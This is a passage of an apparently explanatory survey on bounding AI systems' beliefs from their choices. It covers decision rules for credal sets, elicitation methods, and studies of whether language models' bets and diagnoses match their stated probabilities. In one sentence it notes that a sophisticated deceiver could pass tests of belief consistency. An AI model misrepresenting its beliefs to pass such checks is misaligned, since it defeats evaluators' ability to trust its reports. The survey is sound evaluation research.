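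The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of one system. In the earlier example, the system chose the ticket in 73 per cent of runs against a sure 0.4 and in 27 per cent against a sure 0.6. Suppose it has a fixed precise credence, overlooks an option in at most 30 per cent of runs, and makes no other errors. If its credence were below 0.4, it would take the sure 0.4 whenever it considered both options, so it would choose the ticket in at most 30 per cent of runs. Its credence must therefore be at least 0.4, and by the same argument at most 0.6. If the observer instead assumes a limit of 20 per cent on overlooking, no credence fits the shares, and if the limit is 75 per cent, every credence does.

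### Rules that rank every option

An observer who can't get more evidence can instead make stronger assumptions about the agent's decision rule. Some rules give each option a single value, even for an agent with a credal set, and require the agent to choose the option with the highest value. An agent that follows such a rule rejects every option it doesn't choose, except those tied for the highest value.

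The maxmin rule is the simplest example. Under it, a ticket on arrival is worth *l* and a ticket on non-arrival is worth 1 − *u*, so the four picks at the start of this section put *l* between 0.45 and 0.5. Suppose the system also picks a ticket on non-arrival over a sure 0.3, but a sure 0.35 over that ticket. Then 1 − *u* is between 0.3 and 0.35, so *u* is between 0.65 and 0.7, and the six picks together bound both ends of the credal set.

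This result depends on the system being as cautious as the maxmin rule requires. A more general rule, α-maxmin, gives a weight of α to an option's worst case and 1 − α to its best. The values of the two tickets are then

arrival: α*l* + (1 − α)*u*

non-arrival: α(1 − *u*) + (1 − α)(1 − *l*)

and their sum is

1 − (2α − 1)(*u* − *l*)

An observer can find these values by looking for the sure payment that the system values as much as each ticket. Suppose they are 0.3 for arrival and 0.5 for non-arrival, which add up to 0.8, so (2α − 1)(*u* − *l*) is 0.2. A system with an α of 1 would then have a credal set from 0.3 to 0.5, and a system with an α of 0.75 would have one from 0.2 to 0.6. Both systems value every ticket on the shipment identically, so offering more sure payments wouldn't distinguish them. Bose and Daripa (2022), in *Eliciting ambiguous beliefs using constructed ambiguous acts*,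 likewise note that typical choice problems can't identify the model because α interferes with observing beliefs.

The observer can still narrow down the credal set without knowing α. Subtracting the second value from the first gives *l* + *u* − 1, which doesn't depend on α, so the midpoint of the set is 0.4 in either case. Since α can't exceed 1, the set is at least 0.2 wide, which rules out a precise credence. Since *l* can't be negative, the set is at most 0.8 wide. So *l* is between 0 and 0.3, and *u* is between 0.5 and 0.8. If the values had added up to exactly 1, the observer could not have distinguished a precise system from an imprecise one with an α of 1/2.

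Researchers also disagree about whether such a set describes beliefs at all. Nehring (2016), using the maxmin rule as an example, argues that a mathematical representation of choices may suggest a psychological story, but that formal inference from behaviour cannot by itself establish anything beyond behaviour. This matters less here, because the observer uses "credence" only for whatever best represents the system's choices. But the observer still has to choose between an interval from 0.3 to 0.5 and one from 0.2 to 0.6, and choices between tickets and sure payments give no reason to prefer either.

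### Separating beliefs from caution

In *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2024) solve the problem by replacing sure payments with an urn whose contents are partly unknown. For example, the subject might learn that at least 20 of 100 balls are red and at least 20 are blue, but nothing about the other 60. The chance of drawing red could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The experimenter looks for an urn that makes the subject indifferent both between betting on the event and betting on red, and between betting against the event and betting on blue.

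If the subject applies the same α to the urn as to the event, that urn's interval is the same as the subject's interval for the event. The values of the two bets on the urn must have the same sum as those of the two bets on the event, so the intervals have the same width. The values must also have the same difference, so the intervals have the same midpoint. The method fails only if α is exactly 1/2, because width then has no effect on choice.

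A few picks give useful bounds if α is above 1/2. If the system picks the ticket on arrival over a bet on red, and the ticket on non-arrival over a bet on blue, its credal set lies inside the urn's interval, here from 0.2 to 0.8. If it picks the urn both times, its credal set contains the urn's interval. For example, if it picks both bets on an urn with at least 45 red and 45 blue balls, its set includes everything from 0.45 to 0.55. Abdellaoui and colleagues search for the matching urn by narrowing the gap between urns of these two kinds.

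They tried the method on 233 students in three experiments. In one, the students bet on the colour of a chip from a bag after seeing the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. Most of the intervals had some width, and they were narrower when the students had more information. They were mostly similar to the intervals the students stated directly, although the stated ones tended to be wider when the students had plenty of information. Such checks matter even more for a language model, which may not treat a described urn and a real shipment with the same caution.

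*Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) uses a different menu, which includes a hedge. Suppose one option gives a 60 per cent chance of a prize if the shipment arrives, another gives a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't, and a third gives a 24 per cent chance either way. A maxmin agent with a credal set from 0.3 to 0.5 values the first at 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the second at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it takes the third. In general, when the first two chances are 1 − *t* and *t* and the third is their product, a maxmin agent takes the hedge if *t* is strictly between *l* and *u*, and one of the bets if *t* is outside that range. Varying *t* therefore reveals the whole interval. A precise agent is willing to hedge only when *t* equals its credence.

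Seidenfeld and colleagues used this menu, with differently scaled payoffs, to test whether a credal set contains 0.4. If the system takes the hedge, E-admissibility and maximality also imply that 0.4 lies between *l* and *u*. If it takes one of the bets, 0.4 can't be strictly between *l* and *u* under the maxmin rule, but it can be under the other two rules, because the system may have permitted the hedge without picking it.

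Under α-maxmin, hedging gives only an inner bound on the credal set if α is between 1/2 and 1. A system with an α of 0.75 and a credal set from 0.2 to 0.6 takes the hedge only when *t* is between 0.3 and 0.5, exactly as a maxmin agent with a credal set from 0.3 to 0.5 would. In the appendix to the published version of *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets*, Schmidt acknowledges that perceived ambiguity can't be separated from the agent's attitude to it for such general classes of preferences.

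### What remains without a complete rule

Manski prefers not to assume a complete rule. In *More on random utility models with bounded ambiguity* (2018), he observes that theorists don't agree on how people with incomplete expectations choose, or on how they should. But theorists largely agree that such people shouldn't take an action that maximality excludes, and this implies bounds on the share of people who choose an action *c*. The lower bound is the share for whom *c* beats every alternative under every function, and the upper bound is the share for whom no single alternative beats *c* under every function.

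These bounds are still informative across many cases. In the earlier example of 400 shipments, the system took 60 per cent of the tickets over a sure 0.5. If it has a credal set for each shipment, then *u* is at least 0.5 for at least 60 per cent of them, and *l* is above 0.5 for at most 60 per cent. The average of *u* is therefore at least 0.3, and the average of *l* is at most 0.8. A precise system's average credence would have to lie between these two numbers, but here they bound different quantities, so they allow anything from exact credences to complete indeterminacy.

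Manski's own aim is to learn about preferences when the analyst knows only a range for people's expectations. He takes the choice between driving and public transport as an example, where analysts usually assume that commuters expect the travel times that a traffic model predicts. Suppose a commuter's utility from taking the train instead of the car is

*k* + *m* × (minutes the commuter expects to save) + noise

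where *k* is how much commuters like the train apart from its speed, *m* is the value of a minute and can't be negative, and the noise is logistic. Half the commuters take the train. If they may expect to save anything from −10 to 20 minutes, then *k* − 10*m* ≤ 0 ≤ *k* + 20*m*. Any value of *k* satisfies this if *m* is large enough, so the choices reveal nothing about whether people like trains. If everyone expects to save between 5 and 20 minutes, *k* + 5*m* can't be above 0, so *k* can't be positive. Manski proves the general point that the analyst can't bound *k* at all if the expected saving could be positive or negative for almost everyone.

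With two options, Manski's bounds are the same whether each person has an exact expectation somewhere in the range or entertains the whole range. The difference between a precise and an imprecise agent was large in the record of four picks because a precise system's picks all depend on the same belief. Manski observes only one choice per person and lets expectations vary freely from person to person, so he never has to combine two choices that depend on the same belief.

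## Whether language models' choices fit the assumptions

A language model's choices yield valid bounds only if the model has a fairly stable belief and acts on it by roughly the assumed rule. Researchers have checked models' decisions against the probabilities the models state, their other decisions, and their answers when the same question is reworded. Models that reason at length before answering do much better on these checks than models that answer straight away, but they still fail some.

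### Stated probabilities and diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions carry information missing from their stated probabilities. They used four medical tasks. Two drew on real patient data, for heart disease and diabetes, and two on probability models that a paediatrician had built for children with fever and for crying babies. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. For each task they sampled 200 patients and repeated the questions five times. The model stated the probability that a patient had the condition in one context window, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred.

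Yamin and colleagues made no assumption about how much the model valued a correct diagnosis or disliked deferring. They allowed for any agent that chooses the probability λ(*a*) of taking each action *a* so as to maximise

Σ λ(*a*) × (expected utility of *a*) − *C*(λ)

where *C* is a convex cost that can make the agent spread its choices over several actions. One version of *C* produces the logistic noise discussed earlier, and another penalises departures from a default policy. The agent's utility may depend on the action and on whether the patient has the condition, but not on the patient's other details. Without this restriction any decisions would fit, because the model might simply like diagnosing patients of a certain age.

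Such an agent uses a patient's details only to form its credence. Once the credence is fixed, only chance affects the decision, so the decision can't help anyone predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in half of them. If 0.3 is the credence behind its decisions, the disease should be about equally common in both halves. If 40 per cent of the patients it diagnoses are ill and only 20 per cent of the others are, its decisions reflect something the stated probability leaves out.

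All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. They still failed after the researchers recalibrated the stated probabilities to match how often patients were actually ill. To measure the size of the gap, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. The table gives the average reduction in squared error from adding the decision, along with the results of a second test:

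| Model | Reduction in prediction error | Tasks, out of four, on which decisions clearly follow stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 |

The gap is small on average for the strongest models, but not on every task. On the heart disease task, adding the decision reduced the error by 22 per cent with DeepSeek R1 and by 10 per cent with GPT-5 on high reasoning.

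A model can fail this test even if the same credence determines both its statement and its decision. If it rounds credences of 0.26 and 0.34 to 0.3 when stating them, but diagnoses only patients for whom its credence is above 0.3, its decisions will distinguish between patients for whom it states the same number. A model can also fail if its credence varies from run to run, because the statement and the decision come from separate runs. So these failures don't undermine bounds that use only choices.

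The second test checks whether decisions shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. For each action, let *q*(*a*) be the share of cases in which the model takes it, and let *d*(*a*) be how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. As the stated probability rises, the sum

Σ *q*(*a*) × *d*(*a*)

must not fall. Suppose *d* is 1 for diagnosing the condition, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out. If the model takes these actions in 10, 20 and 70 per cent of cases when it states a low probability, and in 50, 30 and 20 per cent when it states a high one, the sum rises from 0.2 to 0.65. Yamin and colleagues didn't know the values of *d*, so they sorted the patients into five groups by stated probability and used a linear program to find the values that made the sum rise most steadily from group to group.

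Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed. Another six were compatible with a sum that never falls, although the data didn't clearly show that it rises at every step. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly failed, and by a small margin. On the crying task, the same model's decisions followed its stated probabilities more steadily than in any other combination, but they also carried the most information about the outcome beyond what those probabilities conveyed.

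Yamin and colleagues prove that if utility is unrestricted, no further test of such data can show more than these two. A model that passed both would behave, on the cases tested, exactly like some noisy utility maximiser whose credence is the stated probability. The first test alone isn't enough, because a model that stated random numbers and took random actions would pass it. Passing both still wouldn't prove that the model holds the stated credence, and the researchers note that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass.

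Passing both tests also wouldn't show that a model has a precise credence. A model choosing between two diagnoses could have a credal set running from 0.1 below its stated probability to 0.1 above, and pick each diagnosis at a fixed rate whenever both are permissible. It would pass both tests because its decisions would depend only on the stated probability and chance, and would shift in the right direction as that probability rose.

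Stated probabilities can also contradict each other. If a model gives a 0.4 probability that a patient like this one exercises, a 0.1 probability of diabetes for those who exercise and a 0.3 probability for those who don't, its overall probability of diabetes should be 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22. Yamin and colleagues ran checks of this kind on all four tasks, and the language models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model fitted to the true probabilities. No language model was consistently best, and those whose stated probabilities matched their decisions well didn't necessarily do well on these checks.

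### Bets against stated beliefs

Older models sometimes act against their stated probabilities. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models about questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence both by asking for a number and by reading the probability it gave to the answer "true". In a separate prompt, they showed the model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs to maximise a stated utility function.

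A model with a credence of 0.7 should bet on an event if the market's probability is 0.6. In every setting, each model bet in the direction implied by its confidence at most 79 per cent of the time, and in many settings GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet the wrong way more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best ones, on average, than bets of zero would have been.

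The models saw the market's probability only when they bet, and seeing it may have changed their credences. But a model that moves its credence from 0.7 part of the way towards a market probability of 0.6 should still bet on the event. Poor arithmetic is also an unlikely explanation for most of the models. When the researchers offered bets on a fair coin at market probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, six of the seven models always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amounts.

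Another possible explanation is that a model bets on whichever outcome it considers more likely, regardless of the odds. If its credence is 0.7 and the market probability is 0.8, it should bet against the event, but it might bet on the event because 0.7 is above one half. A fair coin can't reveal this mistake because both sides are equally likely.

The models' bets were consistent with each other, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the direction of a model's bets under linear and logarithmic utility. Some credence might therefore fit a model's bets even when the credence it states does not. But each question had only one market price, which isn't enough to show that a credence guides the bets. An observer could test this by offering the same bet at many prices. As the price rises, a model that acts on a precise credence should switch only once, from betting on the event to betting against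 it.

Pal and colleagues found weaker conflicts in a trivia task where models could call a search tool that always gave the right answer. They told the models to search only when unsure. Models generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but for some the relationship was close to zero. Across all the experiments, consistency was only weakly correlated with calibration (0.17 on average) and more strongly correlated with accuracy on the task (0.51).

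Bounds computed from known payoffs are especially vulnerable to error when a model's choices don't respond to those payoffs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models gave useful estimates of their own confidence but mostly kept answering when the prompt attached heavy penalties to errors and let them abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and abstaining earns nothing. If points are utilities, answering implies a credence of at least 0.9 in being right. But a model that answers out of habit might have a credence of 0.6, and the observer's lower bound would then be far too high.

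### Gambles and unknown odds

When the odds are explicit, some reasoning models behave much as expected utility theory prescribes. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several model families on four axioms that together imply expected utility: completeness (the agent can compare any two options), transitivity, continuity, and independence (mixing two options with the same third one doesn't reverse their ranking). Models without reasoning enabled often violated these axioms, and models with it complied more often.

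The researchers then studied Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, in more detail. They had it choose between sure payments and lotteries with known odds, and recorded how often it gambled. Its choices switched sharply where the two options had equal expected payoffs. It weighted outcomes by nearly their stated probabilities, and its estimated utility was close to linear in the payoff. These results support treating payoffs as utilities for this model, at least for gains at known odds.

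Qwen3-4B usually preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to a bet on an urn with an unknown mix of colours. This looks like ambiguity aversion, but one such menu doesn't rule out a precise credence, because a model that gave the winning colour a probability below 1/2 would make the same choice. Even if the model also avoided betting on the other colour, it might have a credence of exactly 1/2 and break ties in favour of known odds.

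The observer could settle the matter by lowering the known chance to 45 per cent. If the model still chose it over a bet on each colour in turn, no precise credence would fit its choices. Like Levi's agent that declined two opposite bets, the model would need a credal set at least 0.1 wide. The maxmin rule, or an α-weighted rule that leans towards the worst case, would then explain these choices.

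*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) also found a contrast between kinds of model. It compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of people and of a rational agent that maximises expected payoff, and the models fell into two clusters. Reasoning models came close to the rational agent, and their choices changed little with the order of the options, whether the prompt described outcomes as gains or losses, or whether the model learned the odds from a description or from a history of results. Conversational models were less rational and responded to all of these. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

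Tests that let a model divide a budget are rarer. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods, in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its choices came within about 0.3 per cent of fitting some utility function, on the same kind of scale that Dembo and colleagues used for people. But such a test is fairly easy to pass with two goods and few budgets. It also checks only whether some ranking of the combinations fits the choices, not whether a credence and a utility function together explain them. In August 2026, Andrews wrote that nobody seemed to have applied SARSEU or a related test to language models' choices.

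Researchers also dispute how stable language models' utilities are. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argued that larger models have coherent values, which an observer can recover from forced choices between statements. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, systematically varied these choices and concluded that earlier work may have overstated the coherence. Models with time to reason were again less incoherent. An observer who computes joint bounds on belief and utility therefore shouldn't assume that the utility behind one set of menus also applies to another.

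### Wording, moods and separate runs

If a model's choice depends on how the prompt describes the decision, the observer may infer the wrong inequality from that choice. Smolin and Wilder tested this with matched prompts. In the first, they told a model to act if the probability of some event exceeded one third. In the second, they said that failing to act when the event occurred was twice as bad as acting when it didn't. In the third, they described acting as a bet that won two points or lost one. An agent that maximises expected points would have the same threshold for acting, a credence of one third, in all three cases. They repeated the test for thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, using 500 cases each from screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

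GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models with illustrated thresholds, acted at close to the instructed threshold however the prompt described the decision. Weaker models departed further from it and often required a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. Suppose a weak model needs a credence of 0.5 to accept a bet at two to one. If it refuses, an observer who assumes that points are utilities will conclude that its credence is at most 1/3, but the refusal shows only that its credence is at most 0.5.

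The observer could use the model's estimated threshold instead of the instructed one. But Smolin and Wilder used the models' stated probabilities to set the scale for their thresholds, so bounds corrected in this way would no longer come from choices alone.

They also tried describing each case with two hidden numbers instead of one, but this did not detectably improve their predictions. A second number might have helped if the models had credal sets whose lowest and highest probabilities varied separately. The result is only weak evidence for precise credences, though, because all the bets were on the event, and the natural way to reveal both ends of a credal set is to offer bets for and against the event.

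Mood can affect a model's choices more than wording does. When Tak and colleagues used the prompt to put Qwen3-4B in a state of mild fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. If an observer offered this model a choice between tickets on the shipment and sure payments, it would take every payment. Treating payoffs as utilities, the observer would conclude that the model was almost certain the shipment wouldn't arrive. When the researchers instead induced fear by altering the model's internal activations, it became more cautious but still responded to the odds.

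Even with a fixed prompt, a model can reach different beliefs in different runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five times without stating a number, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning. A model's decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities it gave after the same reasoning than from those it gave after different reasoning.

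A model's credence may differ between runs, so combining its pick from one run with its pick from another could produce a contradiction even if each run was perfectly rational. To learn about a single belief, an observer can let the model reason once and then present each menu in a separate copy of that context. Every pick would then follow from the same reasoning, without influencing the others.

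A model may also give an answer that isn't on the menu. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes an index of how likely the answer is to be on the menu. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases where they could interpret all 16 of a model's answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, they kept 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases. By dropping the rest, they assumed that those cases resemble the ones they kept. A more cautious observer can treat unusable answers like the missing replies in the earlier survey example, so that each choice share becomes a range.

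### Relaxing the inequalities

When violations leave the identified set empty, the observer can look for the smallest change that would make some credence fit. In the earlier contradictory example, the system took a ticket on arrival by Friday over a sure 0.3, a ticket on arrival at the weekend over a sure 0.35, and a sure 0.6 over a ticket on either. If *a* and *b* are its credences in the two arrival times, giving every inequality the same slack ε produces

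*a* ≥ 0.3 − ε, *b* ≥ 0.35 − ε and *a* + *b* ≤ 0.6 + ε

The first two imply that *a* + *b* ≥ 0.65 − 2ε, so the third can hold only if 3ε is at least 0.05. The smallest possible slack is therefore about 0.017. (The system's fourth choice, a ticket on a later arrival or none over the ticket on Friday, causes no conflict.)

With exactly this much slack, only *a* = 0.283 and *b* = 0.333 fit. The credences look this precise only because the observer stopped at the smallest value of ε that works. More contradictory choices would have required more slack and could still have left a single point. It is better to decide how large an error is plausible and to show how the bounds depend on it. A slack of 0.03 puts *a* between 0.27 and 0.31, and a slack of 0.05 puts it between 0.25 and 0.35.

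The observer may instead think the system made one outright mistake but chose correctly on the other menus. Dropping each choice in turn leaves *a* either at most 0.25 or between 0.3 and 0.5. This set is much wider than the relaxed ones, because a mistaken choice could be wrong by any amount.

The smallest slack also equals the guaranteed loss per unit staked on the contradictory choices, which lose 0.05 units on three one-unit tickets, or about 0.017 per unit. By the duality theorem of linear programming, a similar equality holds for stated probabilities. If each probability may move up or down by as much as the slack, the smallest slack that makes the probabilities coherent equals the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked against them.

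*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports this profit for 15 models. In the baseline test, GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions about each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 per cent of the stake and reached 1 per cent in six cases. So the model's forecasts were incoherent, but on average, changing each probability by at most 0.002 would have made them coherent. Rounding can't explain the incoherence, since the model reported probabilities to four decimal places.

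Budget data require a different relaxation. SARSEU compares larger purchases with smaller ones, and Andrews proposes counting a comparison only if the larger amount, multiplied by a factor *e* of at most 1, still exceeds the smaller one. The index *E* is the largest value of *e* at which the data pass this relaxed test. It equals 1 if the data satisfy SARSEU, and otherwise it is the ratio of two of the amounts bought.

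In the earlier example of a violation, the system first bought 5 arrival and 2 non-arrival tickets, which required odds of arrival of at least 2. It then bought 8 arrival and 9 non-arrival tickets, which required odds of at most 1. The violation depends on comparing 5 with 2 and 9 with 8. The second pair is closer, so *E* is 8/9, or about 0.89. At that value the comparison of 9 with 8 no longer counts, so only the first purchase restricts the odds, and the credence in arrival is at least 2/3.

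If the system had bought 30 non-arrival tickets instead of 9, the closer pair would be 5 and 2. *E* would be 0.4, the first purchase would no longer restrict the odds, and the credence would be at most 1/2. The relaxation therefore keeps the restriction from the more lopsided purchase and drops the other. Andrews designed *E* to measure and penalise incoherence, and anyone who uses it to bound credences should report which comparisons it discards.

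Echenique, Imai and Saito's index instead lets the credences vary from one purchase to the next and finds the smallest variation that makes the data fit. (Varying the prices or the weights on utility gives the same index.) In the example, the odds must be exactly 2 for the first purchase and exactly 1 for the second, which correspond to credences of 2/3 and 1/2. As with the smallest slack, the result looks more precise than the data justify. The index depends only on the order of the amounts, so buying 30 tickets instead of 9 would change nothing. Letting the credences vary seems the more natural of the two relaxations for language models, since their beliefs appear to vary between runs. *E* makes more sense if the model is careless about small differences in amounts.

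### Allowing for noise or fixing the prompt

If single runs are unreliable, repeating each menu is usually better than adding slack to the inequalities. Under median-zero noise, only the majority choice from each menu is used, so occasional mistakes neither empty the identified set nor widen the bounds. But if a model refuses a bet in most runs because of how the prompt describes it, the majority choice gives the wrong inequality, and repeating the menu won't correct it.

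The logistic model can always fit some credence to the data, because it gives every possible choice some probability. Contradictory data instead lower the estimate of the noise parameter *λ*, and the credence becomes harder to estimate. If a language model takes the ticket in half of all runs regardless of the sure payment, the best estimate of *λ* is 0 and its credence can't be inferred from its choices.

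The noise that Yamin and colleagues allow is more general than either, so their bounds are looser. Suppose a model with two options diagnoses the first patient in 80 per cent of runs and the second in 30 per cent. If diagnosing is worth more when the patient is ill, the model's credence in illness must be higher for the first patient. But neither the noise nor the utility has a known form, so the two credences could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1. The observer can rank the credences but can't tell how high either is.

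An observer can avoid conflicts between prompts without allowing any slack by fixing the wording and role. Suppose the model's choices imply a credence from 0.4 to 0.5 under one description of the shipment, and from 0.55 to 0.65 under another. No single credence fits both. An observer who uses only the first description gets valid bounds of 0.4 and 0.5, but they apply only when the model reads that description. Andrews would fix the role but vary the wording, and count any disagreement as a violation. This approach is sensible for evaluating or training a model, since users will describe the same problem in many ways.

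The observer can instead treat each wording as producing its own credence. The credence then lies between 0.4 and 0.5 under one description and between 0.55 and 0.65 under the other, so the average of the two lies between 0.475 and 0.575. Under a third description, the credence could be anything from 0 to 1 unless the observer assumes a limit on how far wording can shift it.

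## Predicting choices in new situations from bounded beliefs

If a system's credence that the shipment will arrive lies between 0.4 and 0.6, an observer can predict some choices the system has never made. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the shipment arrives and nothing otherwise, with payoffs measured in utility. The system will choose the ticket over a sure 0.35 and a sure 0.65 over the ticket, but the observer can't predict its choice between the ticket and a sure 0.5. These predictions assume only that the credence stays the same. But observers often want to know what a system will do after the world changes, such as when a new carrier takes over the route. The old credence may then be irrelevant, and the choice depends on what the system believes about causes.

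*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict in such cases. Manski derived bounds of this kind for medical treatments, and the paper applies them to AI agents. Its agent is precise and acts on a causal world model. Such a model gives each variable a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from other variables and unobserved factors. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism, for example by fixing its value, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A causal world model therefore implies probabilities for what normally happens and for what would happen under any intervention.

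The observer can't see the agent's world model but assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision available in the training environment. This assumption is plausible for an agent that learned there by trial and error. The observer also knows the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has watched enough decisions and results to know the same probabilities.

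The bounds depend mostly on the assumption that the agent is grounded, and they can be wrong if the agent is wrong about the training environment. A grounded agent with a known utility will choose whatever gives the best results in training, so seeing it do so adds nothing to what the observer already knows about its model. The observer learns from the results of the decisions, which are a very different kind of evidence from choices on a menu.

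### Two world models behind the same behaviour

In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly, and their blood pressure is at one of two levels:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
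| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose the hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both reproduce the table exactly. Under the first, treatment 1 would cure 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 would cure 20 per cent. Under the second, treatment 1 would cure 40 per cent and treatment 0 would cure 80 per cent. An AI with the first model would keep prescribing treatment 1, whereas an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0.

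The drug would not change the blood pressure of the 40 per cent of patients who are at level 1 anyway. Treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 cures half. The AI might believe anything about how the treatments would work for the other 60 per cent once the drug had changed their blood pressure. Its credence that treatment 1 will cure a new patient is therefore between 0.4 and 1, and its credence that treatment 0 will do so is between 0.2 and 0.8. The believed advantage of treatment 1 runs from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

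These patients correspond to the people who didn't reply in the earlier survey example. The bounds are sharp and narrower than the range from −1 to 1 that applies without data. But they include both positive and negative values, so the observer can't exclude either treatment.

### When an observer can exclude an option

Theorem 1 in the paper covers the general case, in which the agent may also observe a context *c*, such as a patient's symptoms, before it decides. Suppose an intervention sets some variable to the value *z*. Let *m*(*d*) be the average utility of decision *d* in training cases that have both *c* and *z*. Let *P*(*c*, *z*) be the share of such cases when the agent takes *d*, and *P*(*z*) the share that have *z* whatever the context. The expected utility that the agent assigns to *d* after the intervention is then at least

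*m*(*d*) × *P*(*c*, *z*) / [*P*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P*(*z*)]

and at most

[*m*(*d*) × *P*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P*(*z*)] / [*P*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P*(*z*)]

The observer can exclude an option if and only if some rival's lower bound is above that option's upper bound. The rival must be better even if everything unknown about the two favours the option being excluded.

If the decision affects neither the context nor the variable, the condition for *d* to exclude another option *d*\* simplifies to

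*P*(*c*, *z*) × [*m*(*d*) − *m*(*d*\*)] > 1 − *P*(*z*)

The right side is the share of cases in which the intervention would change the variable. In the medical example there is no context, and treatment 1's cure rate among patients at level 1 is 0.5 higher than treatment 0's. The left side is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is less than the right side, 0.6, so the observer can't exclude treatment 0. With the same cure rates at level 1, the observer could exclude it only if more than two-thirds of patients were at level 1 without the drug. Because *m*(*d*) − *m*(*d*\*) can't exceed 1, the observer can never exclude anything when the intervention changes the variable in at least half of cases. The method can therefore predict behaviour only when the situation the intervention creates was already common in training.

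When the observer can exclude an option, the exclusion doesn't depend on the agent having a single world model. The rival option is better under every model that fits the data, so an agent with a set of such models would reject the excluded option under both E-admissibility and maximality.

Data from other environments can narrow the bounds. Suppose the new situation fixes both blood pressure and diet, and the AI is also grounded in a trial that fixed only diet. In that trial, the only unknown cases are the patients whose blood pressure the drug would change. The observer can then take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound across the environments.

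The bounds depend on whether the agent and the observer know what has changed. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure is different, the believed advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the training data. Learning the new distribution narrows this range a little. For an older population in which 90 per cent of patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons, Bellot and colleagues get bounds of about −0.56 and 1 for patients at that level, though these aren't sharp.

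### What weaker and stronger assumptions do to the bounds

Bellot and colleagues relax their main assumptions in turn. The table shows the effect on the example with the second drug, together with one stronger assumption for comparison:

| Assumption | Believed advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| Exact grounding and known utility | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.9 |
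| The AI has its own measure of recovery, which counts at least 90 per cent of the patients who really recover | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The AI's measure may have nothing to do with recovery | −1 to 1 |
| The AI believes that nothing unobserved affects both blood pressure and recovery | 0.5 |

In the second row, the AI may misplace up to a tenth of the total probability for each treatment. The paper's bounds for this case, −0.55 and 0.88, are estimates from random sampling, which can miss the extremes. Moving a tenth of the probability in the least favourable way gives −0.6 and 0.9.

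The AI may also ignore small differences. If 80 per cent of patients were at level 1 without the drug, the guaranteed advantage of treatment 1 would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. The observer could then rule out treatment 0 for an AI that ignores differences of up to 0.1, but not for one that ignores differences of up to 0.3.

The last row assumes that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause. Patients whose blood pressure is at level 1 because of the drug then respond like patients who are at that level anyway, which fixes the cure rates at 100 and 50 per cent. The AI has to believe this assumption; it isn't enough for the assumption to be true. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker version, which applies only among patients with the same value of some third, observed variable. This narrows the bounds but doesn't reduce them to a point.

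### Beliefs about fairness and harm

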